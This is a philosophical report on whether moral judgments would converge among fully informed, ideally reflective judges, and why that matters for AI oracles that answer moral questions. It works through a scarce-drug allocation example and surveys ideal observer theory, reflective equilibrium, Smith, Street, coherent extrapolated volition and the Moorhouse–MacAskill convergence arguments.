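# Empirical evidence on whether more information and reflection make moral judgments converge

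## What it means to say that ideal judges would agree

Many people expect moral disagreements to shrink as everyone learns more and thinks longer. Some philosophers use a similar idea to explain what makes a moral answer correct. They say the correct answer is the one an ideal judge would give, where an ideal judge is an imagined person who has all the relevant non-moral facts, reasons without error and has reflected fully. This report calls that rule the ideal-judge standard. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied the standard to oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions and take no other action. Some of those questions will be moral, and the designers need a rule for answering them that does more than repeat their own opinions.

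Suppose a hospital administrator asks an oracle which patients should get a scarce drug. The hospital has enough to treat either one patient aged twenty or two patients aged seventy. Without the drug, all three will die. With it, the younger patient can expect to live about sixty more years, and each older patient about fifteen.

The oracle is to report what an ideal judge would say. If every ideal judge would choose the two older patients, that instruction picks out one answer, and the only difficulty left is working out what it is. If some ideal judges would choose the two older patients and others the younger one, the instruction picks out nothing, much as "the height of the person in this room" picks out nothing when the room is full. The oracle could side with one judge, report the split or decline to answer, and the ideal-judge standard gives no guidance on which. So the standard needs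 a further assumption, uniqueness: all ideal judges would give the same answer to the question. (They might all say that either choice is permissible. That would still be one answer.)

### Who the ideal judge is

The best-known account of an ideal judge is the philosopher Roderick Firth's. His 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" analysed moral statements as statements about how an ideal observer would react. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact and is "omnipercipient", able to picture all of those facts vividly and at once, including what each affected person would go through. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. Firth admitted that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe quotes this line in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* and objects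 that Firth idealized the observer so far that it is unclear how anyone could know the observer's reactions or why they should bind us.

Firth's list leaves out moral knowledge, as it must. Ben-Moshe points out that a theorist who defines the ideal conditions as the ones that yield right answers is arguing in a circle.

On most versions of the theory, an action is right because an ideal observer would approve of it, and it has no prior rightness for the observer to discover (Kawall 2006, *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*). This matters for whether there is a single right answer. If there were an independent moral truth about the drug and two ideal judges disagreed, at least one of them would be wrong. But if their approval is what makes the choice right, there is no further fact that could settle the disagreement.

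Kawall asks a different question, whether limited human beings could ever know what the observer would say. Kawall's answer, which suits an oracle rather well, is that people can predict the observer's reactions without occupying the observer's standpoint, just as a zoologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. But the worry comes from a passage in which the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord already assumes agreement. Sayre-McCord describes the ideal observer's point of view as "presumably univocal in its deliverances", meaning that it gives a single verdict, and complains that people cannot reach it.

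There is also a variant in which the judge is the asker's own improved self. Peter Railton, for instance, identified a person's good with what that person would want themselves to want if they were fully informed and free of error, and one can treat moral questions in the same way: an act is wrong for you if your improved self would disapprove of it. This asks less of uniqueness. If the administrator's improved self and a patient's improved self disagree, each of them can have a true answer, and the oracle only needs to know who is asking. It does still need the administrator to have one improved self, or at least several that agree. (Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to guide advanced AI by what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, pools everyone's improved selves and so needs a good deal more agreement than that.)

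### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Suppose two doctors disagree about a drug because one of them believes it seldom works in patients over sixty-five. If both see the trial results, the dispute ends. Ideal judges cannot have factual disagreements like this one, because each of them has all the facts.

Now suppose both doctors accept the figures in the administrator's question, but one still holds that two lives matter more than sixty years and the other holds the reverse. Their disagreement is moral, but it may still come from a fault that an ideal judge would lack. One doctor may be biased by being seventy, for example, or may have misjudged what life at eighty is like. A defusing explanation traces a moral disagreement to ignorance, bias or error, and so gives a reason to think the disagreement would not survive among ideal judges. Moral disagreement that would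 remain without any such faults is called fundamental moral disagreement, and if it exists among ideal judges, uniqueness fails.

To settle moral disputes, Kawall advises giving all parties the same relevant information, as much of it as possible, and correcting for their prejudices. This is sensible advice for both doctors, but how much it helps them depends on how much of their dispute is fundamental.

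### A notation

Write J(q, s, r) for the judgment that a person reaches on question q after starting from values s and reflecting along route r. The starting values are the moral convictions that the person brings, and the weights the person gives them. The route is the order in which cases and arguments come up, together with the way the person settles each conflict between them. Full information and freedom from error do not appear as variables because J already includes them. Uniqueness for the question q is then the claim that

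J(q, s, r) = J(q, s′, r′) for all admissible s and s′ and all admissible r and r′.

Whether uniqueness holds depends on which starting points and routes count as admissible. A defender of uniqueness will want to exclude some starting points, such as a taste for cruelty, and some routes, such as those involving threats or brainwashing. These exclusions seem fair, but anyone who excludes enough can make uniqueness true of anything. If only people who already count years of life are admissible, all admissible judges will treat the twenty-year-old. Ben-Moshe's point about circularity applies here too, so a defender cannot exclude a starting point on the grounds that it leads to the wrong verdict.

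Uniqueness can also hold for some questions and fail for others. Ideal judges might all condemn torture for amusement but disagree about the drug. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, concluded that if ideal observers agree on only some issues, the theory supports a position between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. Ben-Moshe reads Adam Smith, whose eighteenth-century "impartial spectator" is a forerunner of Firth's observer, as allowing a similar position. On this reading, each society can form its own spectator, who applies local standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts. A universal spectator, who takes everyone affected into account, sets limits on these local spectators. The limits rule out slavery and genocide but allow the proper degree of politeness to differ between Russia and France.

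### Two ways for uniqueness to fail

People can still disagree after learning everything relevant and reasoning flawlessly. Suppose Ruth starts out convinced that each life counts equally, however long it will last, while Tomas starts out convinced that a rescue's value lies in the time to live that it saves. Both meet these ideal conditions, and no argument they encounter changes either conviction. Ruth treats the two older patients and Tomas treats the younger one, so in the notation, J(q, s, r) changes with s.

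The same person can also reach different conclusions depending on how she reflects. Suppose Ines has no settled principle but is sure about two cases. In a fire, a rescuer who knows nobody's age can reach either a room with two strangers or a room with one, and Ines would save the two. In a transplant ward, one kidney could go to a patient of twenty-five or a patient of eighty-five, and Ines would give it to the younger. The principle she settles on may depend on which case she considers first.

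- Fire first. Ines concludes that one should save the most people. The kidney case has one person on each side, so Ines adds a tie-breaker: where the numbers are equal, save the person with more years ahead. Applied to the drug, this rule favours the two older patients.
- Kidney first. Ines concludes that one should save the most years of life. The fire case already fits, because two strangers of unknown age can expect more years between them than one can. Applied to the drug, this rule favours the younger patient, with sixty years against thirty.

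Ines had the same convictions and facts both times, gave the same verdicts on both cases and made no mistake, so here J(q, s, r) changes with r. This is path-dependence, which means that the outcome of reflection depends on the order or manner in which someone encounters considerations.

An ideal judge, having reflected fully, would compare the two rules, notice that both fit, and look for something to decide between them. That would prevent this particular divergence. But the judge would also have to consider the further cases and arguments in some order, and it is not obvious that they must all support the same rule.

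The two failures are related, because a unique end point for each person is necessary, but not sufficient, for a unique end point for all. If Ines's answer varies with the route, an oracle has no single answer to give even to her. People whose own answers are perfectly steady may still disagree with one another, as Ruth and Tomas do. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, take this point from the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath.

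Reflection may also have no end point. A forum comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, suggests that a person might keep moving among several positions as they return to old arguments. J would then be undefined for that person.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers who talk about reflecting fully on a moral question most often mean seeking reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. John Rawls coined the term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with considered judgments, the ones they make when reasonably well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the answer, and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict,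 the person has to revise one or the other.

In a narrow equilibrium, a person makes their existing opinions more consistent but changes little, which is roughly what Ines did. To reach a wide equilibrium, the person must weigh every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and the background theories that bear on them, from economics to theories of personal identity. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete this process, and an ideal judge is in effect someone who has completed it.

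Rawls did not claim that reflection leads everyone to the same equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he acknowledged that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the starting judgments (s) or the "course of reflection itself" (r) may affect the result. He set the matter aside, and later defenders of the method have accepted this possibility. T. M. Scanlon holds that if two people reach conflicting equilibria, and neither can find a faulty step in the other's reasoning, both views may be equally justified, which is pluralism and not relativism. That may well be a good defence of reflective equilibrium as a way to justify beliefs, but it does not help the administrator decide whom to treat.

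Baumgaertner and Lassiter used a computer simulation to investigate how easily the method produces different end points. They begin with two characters, Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who share a starting point and have considered the same cases. The two then meet a new case in which an intuition conflicts with a principle. Tweedledee ignores the intuition, while Tweedledum changes the principle. Both are applying the method correctly, and the question is whether the difference between them disappears later.

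In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulation, each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and each agent's principle consists of a central case plus a tolerance for departures from it. Some cases come with an intuition attached. When an intuition clashes with the principle, the agent shifts the central case, changes the tolerance, drops the intuition or postpones the case. The design guarantees that every agent reaches an equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten agents who did not communicate. When the agents started from different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. A shared starting principle reduced the spread without removing it, and the spread grew with the number of cases that carried intuitions, since agents can respond differently to each clash. Agents did well at reaching the same equilibrium only when they shared a starting principle,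 habits for settling clashes, a ranking of features, the proportion of cases with intuitions and the order of cases. Even agents who started with the same principle, intuitions and order of cases could reach different equilibria.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulation shows that agents who start from the same place and reflect carefully can still reach different conclusions. It is weaker evidence about how often ideal judges would disagree, because its agents never reconsider a verdict, as an ideal judge could. They chose that rule because it makes equilibrium easier for each agent to reach, but it also makes early choices binding, which would be expected to produce path-dependence.

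### What studies can measure

Nobody can observe J, so researchers study people who have some of the facts and have done some of the reflecting. Researchers differ in what they measure about these people.

Agreement at one time is the share of a group that gives the same answer when asked once. For example, 70 per cent of a hospital's doctors might say they would treat the two older patients. This is only weak evidence about whether the doctors would still disagree after more information and reflection, because those who disagree now may not have finished thinking, and any agreement may come from a shared upbringing or mistake.

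A person's judgment is stable if it stays the same when only the presentation changes. An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by the order in which cases are presented, and a framing effect is a change caused only by wording that leaves the facts the same. Both are relevant to path-dependence. Experimenters can seldom take the same person through two routes, because memory of the first would affect the second, so they usually assign different people to different routes at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in their starting values, so a difference between their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the route. Experimenters cannot tell from this comparison whether the difference would last. For example, Ines might waver between the two rules on Monday but settle on the same one by Friday, whichever case she saw first.

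The direction of change is how the gap between people changes as they gain information or reflect for longer. The gap narrows in convergence, while in polarization it widens between groups that already disagreed. Of the three measures, this one bears most directly on whether people would still disagree in the end, because it tracks whether differences in s wear off. It still requires extrapolation. Suppose 80 per cent of nurses and 40 per cent of surgeons would treat the older patients, and after a day of briefing the figures are 70 and 50. The gap has halved from 40 points to 20, but it might eventually close or stop narrowing at 15.

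These quantities can move in opposite directions. Reflection could make each person steadier but push people further apart, if it mostly helps them work out the consequences of their starting views. People can also come to agree for reasons that have little to do with the question. Baumgaertner and Lassiter mention courts that follow precedent, and teachers who tell a class which analysis of a thought experiment most philosophers accept. Both practices produce agreement whichever answer happened to come first.

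## The case that better-informed judges would agree

### Smith's argument about moral reasons

The philosopher Michael Smith based an argument for uniqueness on what people mean when they say that someone has a reason to do something. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), and again in his retrospective *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith distinguished motivating reasons, the desires and beliefs that explain what someone does, from normative reasons, the considerations that justify doing it. When Tomas tells Ruth that she has a reason to treat the younger patient, he means that she has a normative reason, whether or not she wants to. On Smith's account, she has one if an improved Ruth, whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism, would want her to treat that patient. The improved Ruth makes no factual mistakes about how to get what she wants, has vividly imagined what getting it would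 be like, and has general desires that fit together into one coherent set.

An improved Tomas could meet the same conditions and want something different. Ruth and Tomas would then have different reasons, and neither would be contradicting the other. Smith thought that ordinary moral talk rules this out, because people who say that slavery is wrong mean that slaveholders have a reason to stop, whatever the slaveholders want. He therefore added that a desire grounds a normative reason only if everyone whose desires were immune to criticism would share it. He calls this convergence, by which he means full agreement rather than a narrowing of differences.

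The agreement must also be more than a coincidence. Smith imagines that everyone alive wants only a world with as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but other possible people might want something else, and the moral facts would then be different for them. So he requires agreement among all possible beings whose desires survive criticism.

Smith's account tells us what people are committed to when they talk about moral reasons, but people can be committed to something false. If fully rational people would disagree, the account implies that there are no moral reasons at all. Smith therefore needed grounds for expecting them to agree, and he gave three in a passage that *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* quotes. First, people have entrenched agreements as well as entrenched disagreements. Second, some past disagreements were just as entrenched as today's, and moral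 argument helped resolve them. Third, when a current dispute looks hopeless, we can often explain why without supposing that fully rational people would also be unable to resolve it.

The appeal to history is the most concrete of these. According to *Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom* (McAuliffe and McCullough, 2019), Benjamin Franklin at first resisted the abolition of slavery but changed his mind after thinking about abolitionist arguments and observing black communities. Smith expected such changes to spread as religious thinking lost influence and people became better at critical thinking. He expected arguments to become more refined, people to drop convictions that the arguments did not support, and their desires to follow their beliefs. But he claimed only that argument was among the causes of past agreement. The more that agreement resulted from war, trade or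 older people dying, the less we can learn from it about what reasoning can do.

In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), Sobel objected that Smith had justified neither the claim that moral reasons require convergence nor the claim that we can have some confidence in it. Smith now agrees that his original grounds for expecting convergence were inadequate. He illustrates the problem by imagining two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Shinger is a utilitarian and Shcanlon is a contractualist. Each has examined the other's premises, found satisfactory grounds for rejecting them and reached reflective equilibrium. To show that one of them is not an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to say whose premises were credible without assuming which moral conclusions were right. In 1994 he had blamed bad premises on group-think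 and intellectual arrogance, but he found he could not define either without making that assumption.

Smith now defends a narrower agreement with a different argument. He starts from the idea of an agent, a being that acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them. An ideal agent would reliably do what it had most reason to do, in any circumstances, but other agents or its own later desires could get in the way. Its success is much more secure if all ideal agents want everyone to have the abilities that agents need, and want not to interfere with anyone who is using them. Smith concludes that having these two desires is part of being ideal, and that ideal agents may otherwise differ. He admits that this leaves the weights of the resulting reasons "extremely vague", and he expects people to need social rules to settle many of the details. His argument does not settle the question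 about the drug, since Ruth and Tomas both want to help but disagree about whom.

### Explaining disagreements away

Many moral realists agree with Smith that we can often explain disputes that look hopeless. Moral realists hold that moral questions have objective answers that people can discover. One of them, Richard Boyd, believed that agreement on non-moral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement about everyday moral ones. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) collects the defusing explanations that realists have offered. To see how they work, suppose that Marta wants the law to let doctors end the life of a dying adult who asks for it, and Paul wants the law to forbid this.

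Marta and Paul may be thinking of different circumstances. If she is picturing a ward where morphine has stopped working and he is picturing one where poor patients feel they are a burden, they might agree about both wards. They may also be missing facts, such as how often good care can relieve pain in the last weeks, or how many patients who ask to die later change their minds. If Paul objects because he believes God forbids euthanasia, his objection depends on whether such a God exists, which realists count as a non-moral question that an ideal judge could answer.

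Other explanations concern how people think. Marta may be influenced by self-interest, since she is paying for her father's nursing home. Paul, a doctor who worries more about his colleagues than about their patients, may be partial. Either may also reason badly, as Paul would if he said that doctors must never do anything that shortens a life, yet approved of switching off a ventilator when the patient asks. Finally, their moral theories may be underdeveloped. Perhaps neither has worked out whether killing is worse than letting die, or what makes death bad for the person who dies. Fitzpatrick cites the philosopher Norman Daniels's suggestion that part of the dispute between utilitarians and followers of Rawls rests on different theories of what a person is. If so, some disputes that seem to be about values may be easier to resolve once people see what else they depend on.

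Marta and Paul might correct all of these faults and still disagree, because Paul thinks that a person's life is not theirs to end and Marta thinks that it is. A realist could still say that the question is too hard for human beings, or that it has no determinate answer. Fitzpatrick points out that realism does not require complete agreement, even among fully informed, rational and impartial people. This may be enough to defend realism, but not uniqueness on this question, unless the ideal judges would all recognize that it has no answer.

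A possible cause of a disagreement may not be the actual one, so the length of the list is not in itself evidence that ideal judges would agree. For example, the nursing-home bills explain Marta's view only if having someone else pay them would change her mind.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed applying similar corrections to everyone's wishes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred would choose box B if he knew this, and Yudkowsky calls that informed choice his "volition", as distinct from his decision. Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to work out humankind's volition in this way and act on it.

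In Fred's case, the AI applies "knew more" by replacing a false belief and keeping the desire. "Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time or a better brain. Someone planning to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see and prefer a much simpler way after another week's thought. The AI also has to work out what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI leaves the killing out of his volition. It also has to consider how people would develop together, because they change one another's minds.

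Yudkowsky did not assume that these corrections would produce a single answer even for one person. He used "spread" for unpredictability in what a person would come to want and "muddle" for self-contradiction. He thought that a wish to be a better person could increase spread as well as reduce it. He expected that if Fred spent years learning enough to design an AI, different possible future Freds would probably design different ones, which makes the outcome path-dependent.

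The AI is to act where wishes cohere, which means that many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement opposes them. This is not a majority vote, since a strong and clear preference among 10 per cent of people might counter a weak and muddled one among 60 per cent. The AI needs more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent something. Where extrapolated wishes diverge, it leaves options open and waits for people to decide. If they are too chaotic to extrapolate, it must not guess. It calls a programmer or shuts itself down, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". (Two days after drafting the rules about how much agreement the AI needs, Yudkowsky had second thoughts. He worried that they would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design.)

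So the proposal does not require every question to have a unique answer, and Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying moral theory for everyone to find. He expected agreement mainly where the need was most obvious. If humanity's extrapolated wishes about the drug were divided as Ruth's and Tomas's are, the AI would leave the choice to the administrator. This seems a sensible rule for an AI with great power, but it does not give the administrator the answer they wanted. Yudkowsky would not have wanted people to use the system as an oracle anyway. He thought they should invent their own philosophies, and feared they might otherwise become unable to answer moral questions without asking the machine.

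Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, rely on a narrower agreement. They believe that people, on reflection, want AI to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and they want developers to train AI systems accordingly. Above this minimum they leave room for a wide range of trade-offs between values, presumably including the one in the administrator's question.

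### Intelligence, reflection and moral opinion

McAuliffe and McCullough try to show that defusing explanations apply to many real disagreements. They argue that differences in intelligence and in the habit of reflecting explain much moral disagreement, so much of it is not between epistemic peers (people with equally good access to the truth).

Deary and colleagues found that intelligence at age ten predicted beliefs at age thirty, including support for gender equality at work and rejection of racism, even after controlling for education. Perales found that more intelligent people in an Australian national sample were more likely to support same-sex marriage. Aharoni and colleagues, and separately Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, linked intelligence to success in distinguishing acts that harm people from acts that merely break a convention. Landy found that less reflective people tend to treat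 breaches of authority, tradition and purity as wrong in themselves.

These findings concern which views able people hold, not how much they agree with one another. McAuliffe and McCullough give no figure for the share of disagreement that ability explains. Intelligent children may also grow up to join social circles where egalitarian views are common, and controlling for education would not fully remove that influence. McAuliffe and McCullough's argument is also circular. They say that people who moralize purity and tradition may not know "which distinctions really count", but the two sides disagree partly about whether purity counts.

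Another of the studies, by Royzman, Landy and Leeman, gives uniqueness more support. Participants considered dilemmas in which following a moral rule conflicts with producing the best result. Reflective participants tended to regard either choice as permissible, while less reflective participants preferred one. If ideal judges all regarded either choice as permissible, uniqueness would hold, but the administrator would still have to choose.

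McAuliffe and McCullough concede that people can use intelligence to rationalize what they already want to believe. Brandt and Crawford, for example, found that more intelligent people were more prejudiced against corporations, Christians and the military. This does not count against uniqueness, because an ideal judge would have no such prejudices. But it means an intelligent person may be a poor guide to what an ideal judge would say.

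### Smyth's objection

Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, doubts that missing facts explain most of the disagreements that matter. One reason is that beliefs that seem factual may actually be moral. In the twelfth century, the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be human. He was addressing Jews directly, so he almost certainly thought they were intelligent enough to understand him. He doubted their humanity because they denied that Jesus was the son of God, and he was right about what they believed. Similarly, medical evidence is unlikely to change the mind of someone who says that euthanasia destroys something sacred.

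Smyth's other reason is that people often find factual arguments for what they already feel. Someone who wants to exterminate cockroaches may say they spread disease, but would probably still want to do so after learning that they don't. Smyth thinks arguments about capital punishment are often like this. Supporters say it deters murder, but even if it deterred nobody, most would still think the worst murderers deserve to die.

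Smyth adds a rough calculation, which assumes that intuition produces 75 per cent of moral beliefs and factual beliefs produce the rest. If we pick two moral beliefs at random, there is about a 56 per cent chance that intuition produced both (0.75 × 0.75) and about a 6 per cent chance that factual beliefs did (0.25 × 0.25). He concludes that missing facts can definitively explain away only that 6 per cent of disagreements. But the 75 per cent is an illustrative assumption, and people on opposite sides of an issue are not a random pair. If both sides in a dispute over a vaccine rely on beliefs about its safety, for example, the calculation greatly understates the chance that missing facts explain their disagreement.

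Smyth objects to the realist's claim to moral knowledge and deliberately leaves ideal judges aside. His objection still weakens the case for uniqueness, because supplying the facts may not end a disagreement that ignorance did not cause.

The best reply, which Fitzpatrick had already developed, accepts much of this psychology. People absorb their society's norms without noticing, apply them quickly and automatically, and seldom examine the results, partly because reflection takes effort and partly because many societies discourage dissent. Most moral disagreements are therefore between people who have not tried to reach wide reflective equilibrium, and the persistence of these disagreements does not show whether they would continue if people did try. Fitzpatrick makes this point about the magistrate-and-mob dispute, in which Chinese and American students disagreed about framing an innocent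 man to prevent a riot. Lack of reflection is thus another defusing explanation, because an ideal judge has, by definition, reflected.

Wide reflective equilibrium may also demand more than critics suppose. On some accounts, a person's beliefs must be consistent and must also support and explain one another, and few inherited moralities would meet that standard without extensive revision. The philosopher Michael DePaul would also require people to seek out experiences that might change their minds, such as reading novels and talking with opponents. On his view, Marta and Paul might each have to spend a month in a hospice.

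Smyth answers that if unreflective beliefs are unreliable, the realist's own beliefs are in doubt too, and that a guess about what reflection would do is not evidence. The first point matters less here, because uniqueness could be true even if nobody today had any justified moral beliefs. The second is harder to answer. Unreflective disagreement and unreflective agreement are both weak evidence about uniqueness, and since the agreement may come from a shared upbringing, Smith's appeal to entrenched agreement is much weaker. Fitzpatrick accepts that the reply does not show that reflection would produce agreement, and thinks we cannot say whether it would.

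### What the view predicts

If better information and reasoning lead people to the same answers, even people who are only somewhat better informed should show signs of convergence. Those who study moral questions for a living should agree with one another more than other people do, and the order and wording of cases should affect them less. Some disagreement among ethicists would not refute the view, since they are not ideal judges, but its defenders would need to explain why if ethicists were as divided as everyone else. In the general population, knowledgeable members of opposing groups should be closer in their views than ignorant members are. McAuliffe and McCullough's concession allows for exceptions, but these should occur mainly where people have an interest or a group loyalty to defend.

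Deliberation should also bring people's moral judgments closer together. If Marta, Paul and others like them receive the same evidence and have several days to discuss it, the two sides should disagree less, especially where their dispute was factual. This should happen whichever side speaks first, and the effect should last after everyone has gone home.

If better-informed judges would agree, more moral disputes should end than begin over the centuries, and societies with little contact should tend to settle them in the same way. Fitzpatrick notes that such agreement would not count as evidence if it arose only because one culture came to dominate the others.

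Smith's newer, narrower claim suggests that reflective people everywhere should come to accept that they have reasons to help others and not to interfere with them, but might still disagree about how much each reason weighs. In that case, widespread agreement that slavery is wrong would be weak evidence that ideal judges would agree about the drug.

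## The case that they would still disagree

Knowing more and reasoning better can show people how to get what they value. It is less clear whether they can also show people what to value, and this doubt is the main reason for rejecting uniqueness.

### Street's coherent eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street holds that people's reasons follow from what they already value, and that these starting values could have been different. One of her examples, which Schwartz and Velasco discuss, is Ann, who values counting blades of grass. Suppose Ann learns everything about grass, herself and how other people spend their lives. If she finds she keeps losing count, she has a reason to buy a calculator. But she need not give up counting, because none of the facts she has learned conflicts with valuing it.

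The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that some preferences are irrational in themselves. His example was a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. In a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", Street imagined such a person in detail. Her character, Indy, goes through regular psychological cycles, and during periods that happen to fall on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might from hot coals. Indy seems odd but not confused, because he feels the pain but does not mind it, either at the time or when he looks ahead or back.

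Street accepts that there could be an ideally coherent Caligula who has good reason to torture people for fun. As Walden describes the general position, if someone's indifference to other people's suffering is coherent, there is no ground for saying that they have a reason to ease it. In the notation introduced earlier, J(q, s, r) changes with s, and more information does not prevent this.

Chappell replies in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could infer that it was Tuesday from no longer minding pain. Perhaps, like anyone, he just prefers to have his pains when they will not make him suffer. Chappell therefore offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine produces the whole experience, so Tuesday's suffering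 feels as bad as it would on any other day. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about Tuesday suffering. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

Chappell relies on an intuition that the second choice is irrational, and Street could answer that it involves no inconsistency. But a defender of uniqueness could build on Chappell's reply. A preference that singles out one day of the week for no reason is arbitrary, and we can say so without assuming which moral verdicts are right. That might be enough to exclude Parfit's man. It is harder to exclude Caligula this way, and impossible to exclude Ruth or Tomas, whose principles are simple and general.

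Realists can also insist that Caligula is wrong, however coherent he may be. In the abstract of *Knowing What Matters (draft)* (2011), Chappell argues that Parfit conceded too much to sceptics who appeal to moral disagreement. But if a judge needs only information and good reasoning to be ideal, Caligula could be an ideal judge and still be wrong. Realists must then either give up the ideal-judge standard or require ideal judges to have good values, which brings back Ben-Moshe's circularity.

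The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that Caligula is inconsistent after all, because anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. If she is right, all coherent judges share that value, though Ruth and Tomas could both hold it and still choose different patients. Street has also looked for a less individual starting point. The Bates Student's *Street Explains the Difference Between "Me" and "Not Me"* describes a talk in which she drew on meditative traditions that emphasize how thin the separation between self and others is. If everyone who looked closely enough came to see that separation as thin, concern for others might depend less on where people start.

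### Disagreement without eccentrics

Ann and Caligula are unusual enough that the designers of an oracle might decide not to worry about them, but the philosopher Justin Horn has a more ordinary example, which comes up in Sampson's *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*. Some environmentalists think that rivers, rock formations and mountain ranges are valuable in themselves. Others think they are valuable only if they contribute to the lives of sentient beings. Suppose a company wants to quarry a lifeless mountain that nobody will ever visit or see. Both sides can accept the same geological survey and still disagree about whether the quarry would destroy anything of value.

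Horn suggests that the two sides have different moral intuitions. Reflective equilibrium would not remove this difference, because each side can make its own beliefs fit together. Horn does not say how many disputes are like this one. He regards that as an empirical question.

Richard Rowland, another philosopher, is more willing to guess. He thinks disagreements about eating meat, torture, lying and the death penalty would persist among ideal reasoners. If two such reasoners met, each would know the other had the same evidence and had made no mistakes. Rowland concludes that neither would be justified in keeping their own view, and both should suspend judgment. Every ideal judge who knew about the disagreement would then give the same answer, "I don't know", which would leave the administrator no better off.

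Horn and Rowland both use fundamental disagreement to argue against moral realism, and Sampson replies that their arguments undermine themselves. Both arguments rely on principles about when beliefs are justified, and excellent philosophers disagree about these principles too. If lasting disagreement among ideal reasoners means there is no fact of the matter, there may be no fact about whether Rowland's own principle is correct.

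Sampson's reply may succeed as a defense of realism, but it does not support uniqueness, because he grants for the sake of argument that fundamental moral disagreement is widespread. His reply also makes the outcome Rowland describes, in which ideal judges all suspend judgment, less likely. If ideal judges disagreed about when to suspend judgment, some would keep their original answers.

### Agreement about means

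Smith saw grounds for optimism in how much people already seem to agree. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that this agreement goes very deep. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to accept an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They think this is unlikely, even though they accept that many of today's disputes are really about facts.

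Their first argument is that people agree mostly about goods that are useful for many purposes, such as health, wealth and autonomy. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good in itself, want people to be healthy, and so do those who think that a good life consists in getting what one wants. Neither group values health for its own sake. The two groups can work together as long as people are often ill, but they may disagree once technology lets them pursue their ends more directly. The hedonists' ideal life might eventually be a state of undifferentiated bliss with few preferences left to satisfy.

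Ruth and Tomas are in a similar position. They agree that the hospital should buy more of the drug, and if it always had enough for everyone, they might never find out that they disagreed. Their disagreement matters only when they have to choose between patients.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have strong incentives to conform. For example, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy for much of the nineteenth century, and the US government put intense pressure on it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their present opinion is weak evidence of what they would have concluded by reflecting freely.

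A realist can answer that people also agree about ends. Sampson points out that philosophers hardly disagree about whether pain is bad, whether someone's skin colour is a reason to harm them, or whether a crying baby deserves punishment for waking someone up. Most people who think pain is bad don't think it is bad only because it gets in the way of other goals. This reply is fair for questions like those, but people who agree that pain is bad can still disagree about how bad it is compared with an early death.

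### The walkers

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people have done very little moral reflection so far. They compare people who reflect to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres, two walkers will still be close together, whichever way they went. After a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. A difference of one degree puts them about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about one and three-quarter miles apart after a hundred miles.

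Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that reflection is at least partly a random walk. Suppose two people start at the same point on a line and each repeatedly takes one step left or right at random. After n steps, the typical gap between them (the root mean square) is √(2n) steps, which is about 14 steps after 100 and about 141 after 10,000. The typical gap grows more slowly than it would if they walked steadily in different directions, but it keeps growing.

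A realist would object that good arguments pull people towards the truth. Suppose that before each random step, both walkers cover a tenth of the distance to the same landmark. The typical gap between them then never exceeds about three steps, however long they walk. If they head for different landmarks, though, they end up roughly as far apart as the landmarks are. So whether reflection separates people depends on whether anything pulls them towards the same answer, which is the point in dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison is still a good reason not to infer that people whose views are close now would agree after long reflection.

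They expect advanced technology to make the problem worse. Some people may stay much as they are, while others radically alter their own minds. People may also consult AI advisers with different training and personalities, so even those who began with similar views could reflect in very different ways.

### Free parameters in ethics

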